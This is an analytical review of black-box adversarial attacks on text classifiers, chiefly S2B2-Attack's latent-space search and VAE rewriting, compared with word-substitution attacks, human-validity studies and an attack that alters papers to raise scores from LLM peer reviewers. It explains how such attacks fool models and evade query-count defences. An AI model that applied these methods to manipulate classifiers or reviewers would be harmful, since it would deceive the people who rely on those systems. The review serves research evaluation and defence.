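Attacks on image classifiers used this method several years earlier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes how to estimate the victim's gradient from queries and use the estimate in place of the true gradient in an ordinary image attack. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) instead searched for a Gaussian whose samples were likely to fool the victim. Their algorithm is nearly the same as S2B2-Attack's, with the same margin loss, a learned mean and a fixed variance. *AdvFlow* (2020) adds a pre-trained generative network that turns the noise into an image, so that the adversarial images resemble real data. *Optimus* has a similar role for text in S2B2-Attack.

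An image attack can strictly limit its changes. *NATTACK*, for example, pulls every image back to within a fixed distance of the original. Text has no equally simple measure of distance, so S2B2-Attack has only the similarity penalty, which a large enough drop in the margin can outweigh.

The image attack could also make up to 180,000 queries (300 samples per round for up to 600 rounds), compared with at most 1,000 for S2B2-Attack. Before each update, the image attack subtracted the average loss from every loss and divided the result by the standard deviation, which its developers found made the search more stable.

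Subtracting the average loss matters a lot when there are few samples. Suppose all 20 rewrites have a loss of 3.89, so the losses don't show which direction to move. The average of 20 noise values is typically about 0.22 away from zero by chance, so the formula would still give a gradient of about 0.87, nearly twice the size of the one in the worked example. Subtracting the average makes every loss zero, which makes the estimate zero too. S2B2-Attack's published algorithm doesn't subtract the average, so many of its early moves may be largely random.

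### How far the search moves

The moves are also small. If all 50 rounds produced the same gradient as the worked example, the mean would end up at 0.23, less than a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, so the last 20 candidates would come from almost the same region as the first 20. With these settings, much of the attack's success may come from trying many varied rewrites, at least if the program keeps any successful rewrite it finds along the way.

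The noise is large. It has a variance of 1, the same as a VAE's prior, so if the latent vectors of real texts are spread like the prior, a typical draw of noise moves a vector about 70% of the distance between two unrelated texts. Many of the rewrites would probably be about something else.

The published examples stay much closer to their originals than that. One original is about a hairdresser in "the Gion geisha district of Japan's ancient capital", where "even one bad hair day can cost a girl her career". The rewrite keeps the district and the hairdresser's name, Tetsuo Ishihara, but turns the bad hair day into "one unfavorable hairstyle" that threatens a girl's "professional prospects". BERT labelled the original as world news and the rewrite as business. Another original reports, in a headline and a sentence, that British riders had slipped to third place after the cross-country round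 of a three-day event. The rewrite reports the same result in a single sentence, and BERT's label changed from sports to world news.

This precision is surprising because small steps in the latent space of *Optimus* had changed a text's details. A longer latent vector or a weaker KL term during fine-tuning would let the vector store more detail, which could explain the difference, but Moraffah and Liu report neither setting. They may also have picked unusually good examples, and the average similarity scores are a better guide to their other examples.

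### Results on three classifiers

Moraffah and Liu attacked BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained language model, after fine-tuning each as a classifier. They compared S2B2-Attack with five other sentence-level attacks. The five included the GAN-based attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh, as well as SCPN and SynPG, which are paraphrase generators that rewrite a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern without feedback from the victim model.

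The two remaining attacks are versions of MAYA. As *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) explains, MAYA breaks a sentence into phrases and paraphrases them. If none of the results fools the victim, it continues from the one with the lowest confidence score. Moraffah and Liu used only its sentence-level paraphrases. One version uses labels, and the other selects the candidate for which the victim gives the correct class the lowest probability.

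The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT, followed by the average sentence-encoder similarity between the originals and the rewrites:

| Attack | Feedback used | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | Probabilities | 81.2%, 0.72 | 62.2%, 0.65 | 66.9%, 0.71 |
| MAYA | Probabilities | 75.2%, 0.56 | 54.7%, 0.46 | 52.8%, 0.48 |
| MAYA | Labels | 71.3%, 0.54 | 49.8%, 0.46 | 48.9%, 0.48 |
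| GAN-based | Labels | 70.2%, 0.62 | 44.6%, 0.51 | 38.6%, 0.48 |
| SynPG | None | 66.8%, 0.51 | 35.1%, 0.39 | 45.1%, 0.39 |
| SCPN | None | 63.4%, 0.58 | 38.2%, 0.44 | 48.2%, 0.45 |

S2B2-Attack had the highest success rate and the highest similarity on every dataset. It led the best rival by 6 percentage points on AG News, 7.5 on IMDB and 14.1 on Yelp. Against RoBERTa and XLNet, the lead ranged from 5.6 to 12.8 points. On AG News, the attack was slightly more successful against RoBERTa (83.6%) than against BERT. The attack therefore doesn't depend on its encoder and the victim both being BERT.

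Moraffah and Liu attribute the ranking of the attacks to how much feedback each one uses. This explanation mostly fits the results, but on Yelp the GAN-based attack, which uses labels, did worse than both attacks that use no feedback. The quality of the candidates also matters.

S2B2-Attack had an advantage in this comparison because Moraffah and Liu fine-tuned its generator on training texts from each dataset, but ran SCPN and the GAN-based attack with existing weights from a public library of attacks. A generator trained on thousands of restaurant reviews is likely to write better ones. Fine-tuning the other two attacks on the same texts would have made the comparison fairer.

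All six attacks succeeded more often on the short AG News texts than on the long IMDB reviews. *Optimus* does have difficulty with long texts, but the latent vector can't be the whole reason, because the tasks also differ and attacks without a VAE show the same pattern.

The rewrites also scored best on grammar and fluency. A grammar checker counted the errors in each rewrite relative to the original, and GPT-2 measured perplexity. Lower numbers are better for both:

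| Attack on BERT | Error increase, IMDB | Error increase, Yelp | Perplexity, IMDB | Perplexity, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | 1.45 | 1.67 | 98.6 | 109.8 |
| MAYA, probabilities | 1.90 | 2.17 | 116.4 | 162.1 |
| MAYA, labels | 1.83 | 2.29 | 121.9 | 171.3 |
| GAN-based | 2.98 | 3.22 | 136.9 | 175.2 |
| SCPN | 3.93 | 3.86 | 164.9 | 186.3 |
| SynPG | 4.61 | 4.91 | 238.2 | 264.8 |

The perplexity comparison favours S2B2-Attack because GPT-2 both wrote and scored its rewrites, and a model tends to give lower perplexity to text like its own. The grammar results don't have this problem, and S2B2-Attack does better on them too. All of these measures are automatic. Moraffah and Liu didn't ask people to label the rewrites, so the success rates may include texts whose correct label had changed.

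### The search space and the search method

S2B2-Attack differs from its rivals in both where its candidates come from and how it searches among them. To separate the two, Moraffah and Liu combined three sources of candidates (the VAE, the GAN and a paraphrase generator) with four ways of searching. A blind search gets no feedback, and a label search keeps trying until the label changes. A selective search picks the candidate with the lowest probability for the correct class. The guided search is the one that uses natural evolution strategies. The success rates against BERT were:

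| Search | VAE, AG News | GAN, AG News | Paraphrase, AG News | VAE, IMDB | GAN, IMDB | Paraphrase, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 69.1% | 62.9% | 63.4% | 40.1% | 38.9% | 38.2% |
| Label | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 42.9% |
| Selective | 77.3% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% | unclear | 54.7% |
| Guided | 81.2% | – | – | 62.2% | – | – |

On AG News, the VAE's candidates were better than the others under every search. On IMDB, they had a small lead under the blind and label searches but not under the selective search, where paraphrasing reached 54.7% and the VAE 52.3%. The paper prints the GAN's figure for the selective search as "0.57.4". If that means 57.4%, the GAN had the highest success rate of the three.

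S2B2-Attack's lead on IMDB comes from the guided search, which raised the success rate in the VAE's latent space from 52.3% to 62.2%. On AG News, guidance added only 3.9 points. The VAE helps on IMDB's long reviews mainly because its latent space is continuous, so the search can move through it in a chosen direction. A paraphrase generator returns separate sentences, with no direction to follow from one to the next.

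Moraffah and Liu also omit the guided search for the GAN because, they say, its search space is discrete. That doesn't match the design by Zhao, Dua and Singh, whose generator decodes sentences from a vector of 100 real numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A second network converts an existing sentence into such a vector, so an attacker could add noise with a learned mean to the vector and update the mean in the same way.

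The guided search might still work less well in a GAN's latent space. Moraffah and Liu suggest that a slight change to a GAN's latent vector can change the meaning drastically, and with the same search, the GAN's rewrites were less similar to the originals than the VAE's. But they didn't test guided search with the GAN, so the ablation shows only that guidance helped in the one continuous space where they tried it, not that the attack needs a VAE.

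The ablation is also harder to interpret because its description conflicts with its results. According to the text, none of the attacks used a similarity penalty, to keep the comparison fair. Yet the guided search has exactly the same success rates and similarity scores as S2B2-Attack in the main results, which are supposed to include the penalty. The two descriptions can't both be right, since changing λ changed both success and similarity. If the penalty was used, it would help explain why similarity on IMDB was 0.65 with the guided search and 0.56 with the selective one. The gain in success would then be more impressive, because the penalty tends to lower success.

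The paraphrase columns also seem to mix generators. Their blind results match SCPN's in the main table, while their selective results match MAYA's. So the jump from 38.2% to 54.7% on IMDB can't be entirely due to the better search.

The searches may also have had unequal budgets. Moraffah and Liu give the guided search 1,000 queries but don't report how many the others used. If the selective search chose from 20 candidates, a guided search with 50 times as many would have a large advantage even if its mean never moved. A fairer test would draw 1,000 candidates around the original vector and select the best, without any updates.

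### Queries and access to the victim

Moraffah and Liu compare S2B2-Attack's limit of 1,000 queries with TextFooler's average of about 1,130 on IMDB reviews. They conclude that defences that look for suspicious numbers of queries wouldn't detect S2B2-Attack either. On the shorter texts of AG News, however, S2B2-Attack may need three to five times as many queries as TextFooler or BERT-Attack. An attacker could end each search at the first success, but the published algorithm always runs for the full number of rounds.

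A defence could instead make the probabilities less useful. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* does this by adding randomness to the victim's internal representations of a text, so the confidence scores vary. In its example, the randomness made MAYA continue from a worse paraphrase. S2B2-Attack also relies on confidence scores. It averages over 20 rewrites in each round, which might cancel out some of the added noise, but its gradient estimates are already noisy.

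The attack also needs texts for fine-tuning, and Moraffah and Liu list access to the dataset's training set as a requirement. VAE training doesn't use class labels, so an attacker could probably substitute other texts of the same kind, such as public restaurant reviews. Similar texts would be harder to find if the classifier were for private messages or internal documents.

They also consider the attack to require too much computation for adversarial training, in which developers keep generating new adversarial examples while they train a classifier. With 10,000 training texts and 1,000 queries each, a single pass would require 10 million rewrites. And because the classifier changes during training, examples from an earlier pass may no longer fool it.

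Their last limitation is that the attack works only on discriminative classifiers, which output a probability for each class, and not on generative models such as GPT and T5 used as classifiers. This is probably less restrictive than it sounds, because the search needs only a score for each label, and an attacker can often get one from a generative model by comparing the probabilities of the label words. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports word-level attacks on GPT-2, T5 and Llama 3, using the same three datasets, that worked by reducing the model's confidence. An attacker could try S2B2-Attack on such models without changing its loss.

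In August 2025, Arizona State University advertised the attack for licensing, with security testing of online text classifiers among the suggested uses.

### A later search with a learned baseline

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to a different kind of model, one that receives an image and a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert, and marks the matching object in the image. The attack rewrites the question so that the model marks the wrong area. The reward increases as the overlap between the marked area and the correct one decreases.

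In place of a VAE, the attack uses SONAR, a multilingual text autoencoder with about a billion parameters. It draws latent vectors from a Gaussian centred on the original question, decodes them, queries the victim and updates the Gaussian. Several changes address weaknesses of the simpler update in S2B2-Attack:

- The program learns a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, and subtracts it from each reward. It then standardises the results, so a batch in which all rewrites do equally well no longer pushes the mean in a random direction.
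- It learns a separate standard deviation for each dimension, so the search can become wider in some directions and narrower in others.
- It uses proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the distribution.
- It penalises the squared distance between the mean and the original latent vector. This is cheaper than BERTScore but says nothing directly about the decoded text.

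On the LLMSeg-40k dataset, the attack found an apparently valid paraphrase that reduced the overlap by at least 5% for 29% to 53% of questions, depending on the victim model. The best competing method for each model did so for 21% to 33%. On the ReasonSeg dataset, a competing method that repeatedly prompts a language model for better paraphrases had higher average success against two of the six models.

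Zinkovich and colleagues counted a paraphrase as valid only if a language model gave it the top score and it passed filters for similarity, capitalisation and final punctuation. When they tested this check on 310 hand-labelled pairs, about a third of the paraphrases it accepted had been labelled invalid, so their success rates are probably too high. They also say that some of the paraphrases sound unnatural, which they attribute to the limitations of current text autoencoders. A better search method can't fix this because the decoder still generates every candidate.

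## Do these attacks succeed more often than word substitution, and do they keep the meaning?

S2B2-Attack fooled BERT on 81.2% of AG News texts, while TextFooler, which only swaps words, has fooled BERT on about 85% of them in other experiments. That seems to put word substitution slightly ahead, but the experiments had different rules. The table lists the comparisons with word-level attacks in the main studies of attacks that use a variational autoencoder (VAE):

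| Attack | Victims | Datasets | Word-level baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review generator, Ren and colleagues | Convolutional network | Rotten Tomatoes, IMDB | TextBugger, two gradient attacks, random changes | About 2 points ahead of TextBugger |
| AdvExpander, Shao and colleagues | BERT and several other networks | SNLI, Quora, IMDB | TextFooler, BERT-Attack | Behind both on seven of eight victims |
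| PAEG, Liang and colleagues | Not named in the abstract | Two, not named in the abstract | Not named in the abstract | "Significant" improvement, no figures in the abstract |
| S2B2-Attack, Moraffah and Liu | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | AG News, IMDB, Yelp | None for success, TextFooler for queries | Ahead of five sentence-level attacks |

There is no reliable head-to-head comparison between word substitution and attacks that rewrite a whole text. Of the four attacks, only AdvExpander was clearly compared with word-level attacks on the same victim models, and it inserts phrases instead of rewriting the text. Ren and colleagues probably copied their baseline figures from an earlier paper.

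### Why success rates from different papers can't be ranked

The papers differ in the models they attack, the attacker's access to those models and the number of queries. Success rates for reviews written from scratch also have a different denominator from those for rewrites.

The similarity threshold matters even more. In an invented example, an attack tries to rewrite 10 texts that the victim classifies correctly. For nine of them, it finds a rewrite that changes the label, with similarity scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.55.

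| Lowest similarity accepted | Rewrites that count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% |

The attack, the victim model and the rewrites are the same in every row. A second attack with a 40% success rate at a threshold of 0.9 would beat the first attack at that threshold, but it would look less than half as strong when compared with the first attack's result at 0.5.

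Real thresholds vary at least this much. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran four word-level attacks on the same BERT classifier, first with each attack's usual rules and then with a minimum word similarity of 0.5 for all of them. The success rates are for AG News:

| Attack | Usual minimum word similarity | Usual minimum sentence similarity | Success, usual rules | Success, word similarity of at least 0.5 |
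|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| BERT-Attack | None | 0.2 | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| PWWS | None | None | 65.0% | 16.4% |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | 14.3% | 0.3% |

The original TextFooler paper gives a word-similarity threshold of 0.7, but the version in this test used 0.5. BERT-Attack and BAE take their candidates from BERT, so most of the gap between 79.4% and 14.3% probably comes from the sentence threshold. The extra rule did not change TextFooler, which already had that rule and chooses its synonyms from the same embeddings that measure word similarity.

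TextFooler's sentence-similarity threshold still lets the text drift far from the original in small steps, because it compares the text after each swap with the previous version. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the original instead, at the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

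Using a better search method raises the success rate far less than loosening the rules on which edits are allowed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of altered texts, under the same rules. Under TextFooler's loose rules, the greedy search fooled BERT on 91.1% of film-review sentences and the genetic algorithm on 95.0%. Under strict rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Morris and colleagues conclude that earlier papers reported higher success for TextFooler than for the genetic attack because TextFooler's rules were looser.

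Ren and colleagues' lead of about two points over TextBugger means very little compared with effects of this size. S2B2-Attack's 81.2% isn't comparable with TextFooler's 85.0% either. S2B2-Attack's AG News rewrites had an average sentence-encoder similarity of 0.72, so many of them would fail a threshold of 0.878. But applying that threshold without considering what the score measures would be unfair, because a good paraphrase can lose similarity just by using different words.

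### What people made of word substitutions

Thresholds are only a proxy for human judgement. When Jin and colleagues first tested TextFooler, people gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI examples. Later studies that asked other questions and used more readers had less favourable results.

Morris and colleagues tested 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset. Ten online workers saw each example next to the original, with the changed characters highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy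 motorbike".

Morris and colleagues point out that survey respondents asked only whether two passages are similar tend to say yes because most of the words match, even when the meaning has changed.

They then looked for thresholds at which people did agree that the meaning was intact, and settled on 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The sentence score came from a different encoder than TextFooler's, so the 0.98 can't be compared directly with 0.878. They also added a grammar checker. The table gives the adjusted attack's results against BERT:

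| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in success. Without it, success on the film-review sentences rose from 10.6% back to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. Some of the examples that still succeeded are convincing. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT label the sentence positive.

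These low rates probably understate how many valid attacks exist because, as Hauser and colleagues note, such strict thresholds also reject swaps that people accept. Their own study, however, gave even worse results. For each of the four attacks, they collected 100 swaps with a few words of context and asked workers how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. The share of swaps with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

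Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in a text would be acceptable:

valid share ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and v is the share of acceptable swaps. With v at 24%, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word and a 1.4% chance if it changes three. The average over all the attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning.

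That claim is too strong. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, but acceptable swaps may cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms, which would raise the true share of valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true share is lower, because readers become less forgiving when they see several changes, but they didn't test this on whole texts. Their definition also makes an attack invalid if a single synonym is poor, even when the review is still clearly negative.

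Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers for film and service reviews and surveyed 378 people. In one part of the survey, each person labelled five altered texts and five originals, and never saw both versions of the same text. The texts had at most 50 words, so the results are particularly relevant to attacks on short texts.

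The participants gave the official label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The rate for altered texts was 85.9% for TextFooler, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE. BAE's rate is little better than guessing between positive and negative, yet in Garg and Ramakrishnan's much smaller test, BAE did slightly better than TextFooler. Validity figures from a paper that introduces an attack, including a VAE attack, therefore need independent confirmation.

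The TextFooler studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the texts it produces keep their label but many lose part of their meaning. Keeping the label may be enough for someone who wants an angry review to pass as a positive one, but someone trying to get a false news story past a filter also needs to preserve the false claim.

Automatic measures of grammar and meaning aren't conclusive, because they don't always match people's judgements. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Moraffah and Liu used the same checker to measure the grammar of S2B2-Attack's rewrites. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared human ratings with automatic scores for three attacks and found that a semantic similarity score generally agreed with the ratings, while BLEU, a measure of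 word overlap, did worse. On one collection of Yelp reviews, texts from an attack called HotFlip had high BLEU scores but were poor paraphrases.

### Is whole-sentence rewriting worse?

A generator that rewrites a whole sentence could distort the meaning more than a substitution attack, because it can drop or invent a fact in fluent English, with no odd word to alert the reader. But it doesn't have to fit a synonym into a fixed position, so it could also avoid bad substitutions, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". Shao and colleagues attribute most of the labelling errors on TextFooler's question pairs to bad synonyms like this one.

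The studies of VAE attacks don't show which effect is larger. Ren and colleagues judged the validity only of reviews written from scratch, not of their rewrites, and Moraffah and Liu didn't use human readers.

The closest comparison involves neither a VAE nor an ordinary classifier. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, altered scientific papers to obtain higher scores from four large language models acting as peer reviewers. Besides word-level attacks, they used StyleAdv, a sentence-level attack that rewrites sentences in another style, in this case that of the Bible. The ranges below cover the four models:

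| Attack | Changed characters relative to sentence length | BERTScore | Success rate | Queries per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8% | 0.989 | 85–92% | 47–58 |
| BERT-Attack | 14% | 0.983 | 71–90% | 54–66 |
| StyleAdv | 131% | 0.856 | 82–92% | 25–32 |

StyleAdv changed about ten times as much text as BERT-Attack, and its output was much less similar to the original. It needed fewer queries, but its success rate wasn't clearly higher than TextFooler's. The success rates are hard to interpret. An attack succeeded if the total of eight scores, each out of 10, rose by at least one point. Some of the gains may be luck, because the models' answers varied somewhat at random and each attack tried dozens of versions and kept the one with the highest total. Lin and colleagues don't report how often submitting the unaltered paper that many times would raise the total by a point.

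The BERTScore of 0.856 looks bad for sentence-level rewriting, especially since human reviews of entirely different papers averaged 0.847 against one another in the same study. Reviews and sentences from papers are different kinds of text, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a score near 0.85 evidently doesn't show that two texts mean the same thing. If unrelated texts of the same kind also score about 0.85 on the similarity measure in S2B2-Attack's penalty, they would get a penalty of only about 0.15, which a modest drop in the victim model's confidence could outweigh.

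A low score doesn't show that the meaning has changed, either. Lin and colleagues give examples based on a sentence about a model that can help with "implicit relation discovery". BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit", which altered only two of the sentence's 139 characters (1.4%) but reversed the claim. StyleAdv added "a variety of" and "the" and removed a hyphen. It scored worse on the amount of editing, at about 12% by the study's measure, but its sentence still says nearly the same thing as the original.

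Edit counts are arguably the wrong test of whether a sentence-level attack keeps the meaning. "The service was dreadful" and "I have never been treated so badly by a waiter" share almost no words, but any reader would call both negative. Even among word-level attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and validity, although texts with more changes did look more suspicious. This doesn't show that sentence-level rewrites are valid, though. StyleAdv's published example is also edited much less than the attack's average of 131%, so it is weak evidence about a typical rewrite.

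Lin and colleagues asked 31 students to compare attacked papers with clean ones. Those who made a choice identified the StyleAdv paper 73% of the time and the BERT-Attack paper 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. These results show how noticeable the changes are, but not whether they preserve the meaning. BERT-Attack's "explicit", for example, is easy to overlook because it reads naturally.

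A proper test would run a VAE attack and a substitution attack on the same texts, against the same victim model and with the same number of queries. Readers who haven't seen the originals would label the successful texts from both attacks, mixed with unaltered ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 85% validity, the study would need about 250 texts per attack. It should also include rewrites from the same VAE that didn't fool the victim model. If readers' labels differ from the original labels more often for the successful rewrites than for the failed ones, the search tends to select texts whose meaning has changed.

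Checking labels alone would still miss many changes in meaning, especially in topic classification. A rewritten news story can name the wrong winner of a race and remain a sports story. A second group of readers would therefore need to compare each rewrite with its original. Highlighting the changes, as Morris and colleagues did, won't help when nearly every word is different, so these readers should answer narrower questions, such as whether the rewrite omits, adds or contradicts a fact.

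## How varied are the rewrites, and does variety help defenders?

Papers on generated attacks often present diversity as an advantage over word substitution, as PAEG's abstract does with its promise of varied forms. The word covers at least three different properties:

- how much several rewrites of the same text differ from one another
- how much the rewrites of different texts differ from one another
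- how far the generated texts are from the data the generator learned from

An attacker trying to get one complaint past a classifier needs many rewrites of it, because each one is another attempt. A defender is more concerned with variety across rewrites of different texts, because if an attack ends every review with the same phrase, a classifier can learn to ignore it. Distance from the training data mainly shows whether a generator writes new text or repeats memorised reviews.

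### Measuring variety

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total number of such sequences. For example, three rewrites of a headline might be "Shares drop as oil prices climb", "Shares slip as oil prices climb" and "Shares drop as oil prices jump". Each contains five two-word sequences, which makes 15 in total. Only eight are different, because sequences such as "as oil" occur in more than one rewrite, so distinct-2 is 8/15, or 0.53.

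If the second and third headlines are instead "Costlier oil drags stocks down" and "Stock markets slip after crude jumps", the set has 14 two-word sequences, all different, so distinct-2 is 1. The score tends to fall as a set grows, because common sequences recur, so it is only useful for comparing sets of similar size.

Self-BLEU uses BLEU, the measure of word overlap, to compare each text with the others in the set, and averages the results. Lower values mean more variety. Average pairwise embedding distance compares meanings instead of words:

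D = (1/C(K,2)) · Σ (1 − cos(eⱼ, eₖ))

Here K is the number of texts, eⱼ and eₖ are the sentence-encoder vectors of two of them, and the sum runs over all pairs. If three rewrites have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, D is 0.2.

A large embedding distance between rewrites of one text may only show that some of them have changed the meaning, since the vectors of faithful paraphrases should be close together. An attacker who rewrites a given text wants different words and structures with the same meaning. Embedding distance is more useful for reviews written from scratch, which are supposed to differ in content.

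None of these measures distinguishes good writing from gibberish. Three strings of random words would have a distinct-2 of 1, the same as the three good headlines. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count variety only among valid outputs. They asked language models to write programs for open-ended tasks. A model without instruction training scored as the most varied by embedding distance, but very few of its programs ran. When broken programs were excluded, models tuned on human preferences scored higher.

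For ordinary text, they multiply the distance between two outputs by the validity of both:

d = V(g) · V(g′) · (1 − Sim(g, g′))

This matters for Ren and colleagues' generator, whose Rotten Tomatoes reviews were valid 75% of the time with discriminators and 15% without. Both texts are therefore valid in about 56% of pairs with discriminators and 2% without. If V is 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one, the version without discriminators could never score above about 0.02, however different its reviews were.

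Some papers use "diversity" for another property, the difference between a rewrite and its original. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacked a sentiment classifier by changing the product category of Amazon reviews, so that praise for a knife became praise for a phone case. It reports a BLEU score against the original of 38.8 for its rewrites, 68.9 for TextFooler's and 64.3 for those of a genetic substitution attack, and describes the lower score as better diversity. The lower score shows that its generator changed more of the wording, but a program that returned the same unrelated sentence for every review would score close to zero despite having no variety.

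### One million generated reviews

Ren and colleagues measured diversity by generating one million adversarial reviews from scratch. On average, less than 18% of the four-word sequences in a generated review also appeared in the training data, so the generator was not simply copying whole reviews.

It is hard to know whether 18% is low, though. Real reviews the generator had never seen would also share some sequences with the training data, and Ren and colleagues don't report how many. Bad grammar also lowers the figure. Their published rewrite beginning "I love the book some years ago" contains sequences such as "the book some years", which few people would write.

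The paper also compares the generated reviews with one another, and more than 70% counted as unique. It seems to define a text as unique if every other generated text lacks more than 20% of its four-word sequences.

Short texts pass this test very easily. A 20-word sentence contains 17 four-word sequences, and a word in the middle belongs to four of them. Changing that word removes 24% of the sequences, so two sentences that differ by a single synonym can both count as unique. The test is stricter for long texts. A 200-word review has 197 sequences, so at least ten well-spaced words would have to differ.

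Up to 30% of the reviews failed this test, meaning that another review contained at least 80% of their four-word sequences. Each review was compared with 999,999 others, which makes a near-copy more likely than in a small sample, but a million generated texts can still amount to fewer than a million different attacks. The counts also seem to include invalid reviews, and they don't measure how many different rewrites the generator could make of a single review.

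S2B2-Attack should be well suited to producing varied rewrites, because an attacker can draw repeatedly from the distribution it learns for each text. But Moraffah and Liu's main evaluation measures success, similarity, grammar and perplexity, not diversity. Their published examples show that a rewrite can differ in structure from its original, but not whether 20 rewrites of the same news story would differ in structure from each other or only in small details.

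### Why successful attacks repeat themselves

An attack that selects texts only for success may keep repeating whatever works. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) studies this in attacks on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. The attack makes small changes to a correct caption so that it becomes wrong but CLIP scores it higher than the original. In one example, the attack changes the caption for a photograph of a baby sitting on a bed to say that the bed is sitting on the baby. This is almost the opposite of paraphrasing, because the new caption has to contradict the old one, but the pressure to repeat successful changes is similar.

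They recorded each change as an operation, a part of speech and a word, such as "insert, noun, man". They then calculated the entropy of all the changes in a set of captions:

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of changes of type i. Entropy is zero if every change is the same and highest if all types are equally common. To stop a generator from scoring well by writing arbitrary text, Ahn and colleagues left out captions that differed too much from the original.

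They started with the language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on its own successful attacks. The table gives the results for photographs, with four attempts per image:

| Generator | Success rate | Entropy | Distinct-1 of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 19.2% | 7.57 | 0.130 |
| Trained on its successes | 34.6% | 7.51 | 0.120 |
| Trained on successes from 64 attempts per image | 42.0% | 7.45 | 0.117 |
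| The same, with successes chosen for variety | 42.1% | 7.75 | 0.129 |

Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate but modestly reduced variety, with words such as "man", "woman" and "vintage" recurring often. Entropy fell from 7.57 to 7.45. If the logarithms are natural, that is equivalent to a drop from about 1,940 equally common changes to about 1,720. On videos, entropy rose slightly, although distinct-1 fell. An earlier rule-based attack had a much sharper trade-off between success and variety. One version succeeded on 2.0% of images with an entropy of 7.64, and another succeeded on 7.9% with an entropy of 4.45, equivalent to about 86 equally common changes.

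The last row of the table shows that an attacker can recover the lost variety with almost no drawback. When several captions for an image succeeded, the program kept the one that most increased the entropy of the whole collection, and the model trained on that collection. Neither Ren and colleagues' loss nor Moraffah and Liu's contains a term that directly rewards differences between adversarial texts, so both attacks could produce repetitive texts. A similar selection step would be easy to add to either.

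### Training on adversarial texts

Defenders can use varied attacks for adversarial training. Ren and colleagues added generated reviews, with the requested labels, to the training data, using 4,000 for Rotten Tomatoes and 8,000 for IMDB. They then tested the retrained classifiers on another 1,000 and 2,000 generated reviews, respectively. Accuracy on these test reviews rose from zero to over 90%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same.

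They also compared reviews written from scratch with rewrites of existing ones, using equal numbers of each. With only about 8,000 training sentences to rewrite, they needed a higher attack weight to get enough successful rewrites, and this made the text less fluent. Reviews written from scratch gave similar robustness at a low attack weight, and their English was better. Writing from scratch therefore has a practical advantage for defenders with little labelled data.

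The jump from zero to over 90% is less impressive than it looks. The classifier started at zero because the test contained only texts that had fooled it. Retraining a classifier without any adversarial texts can also change many of its errors, and Ren and colleagues don't report a control for this.

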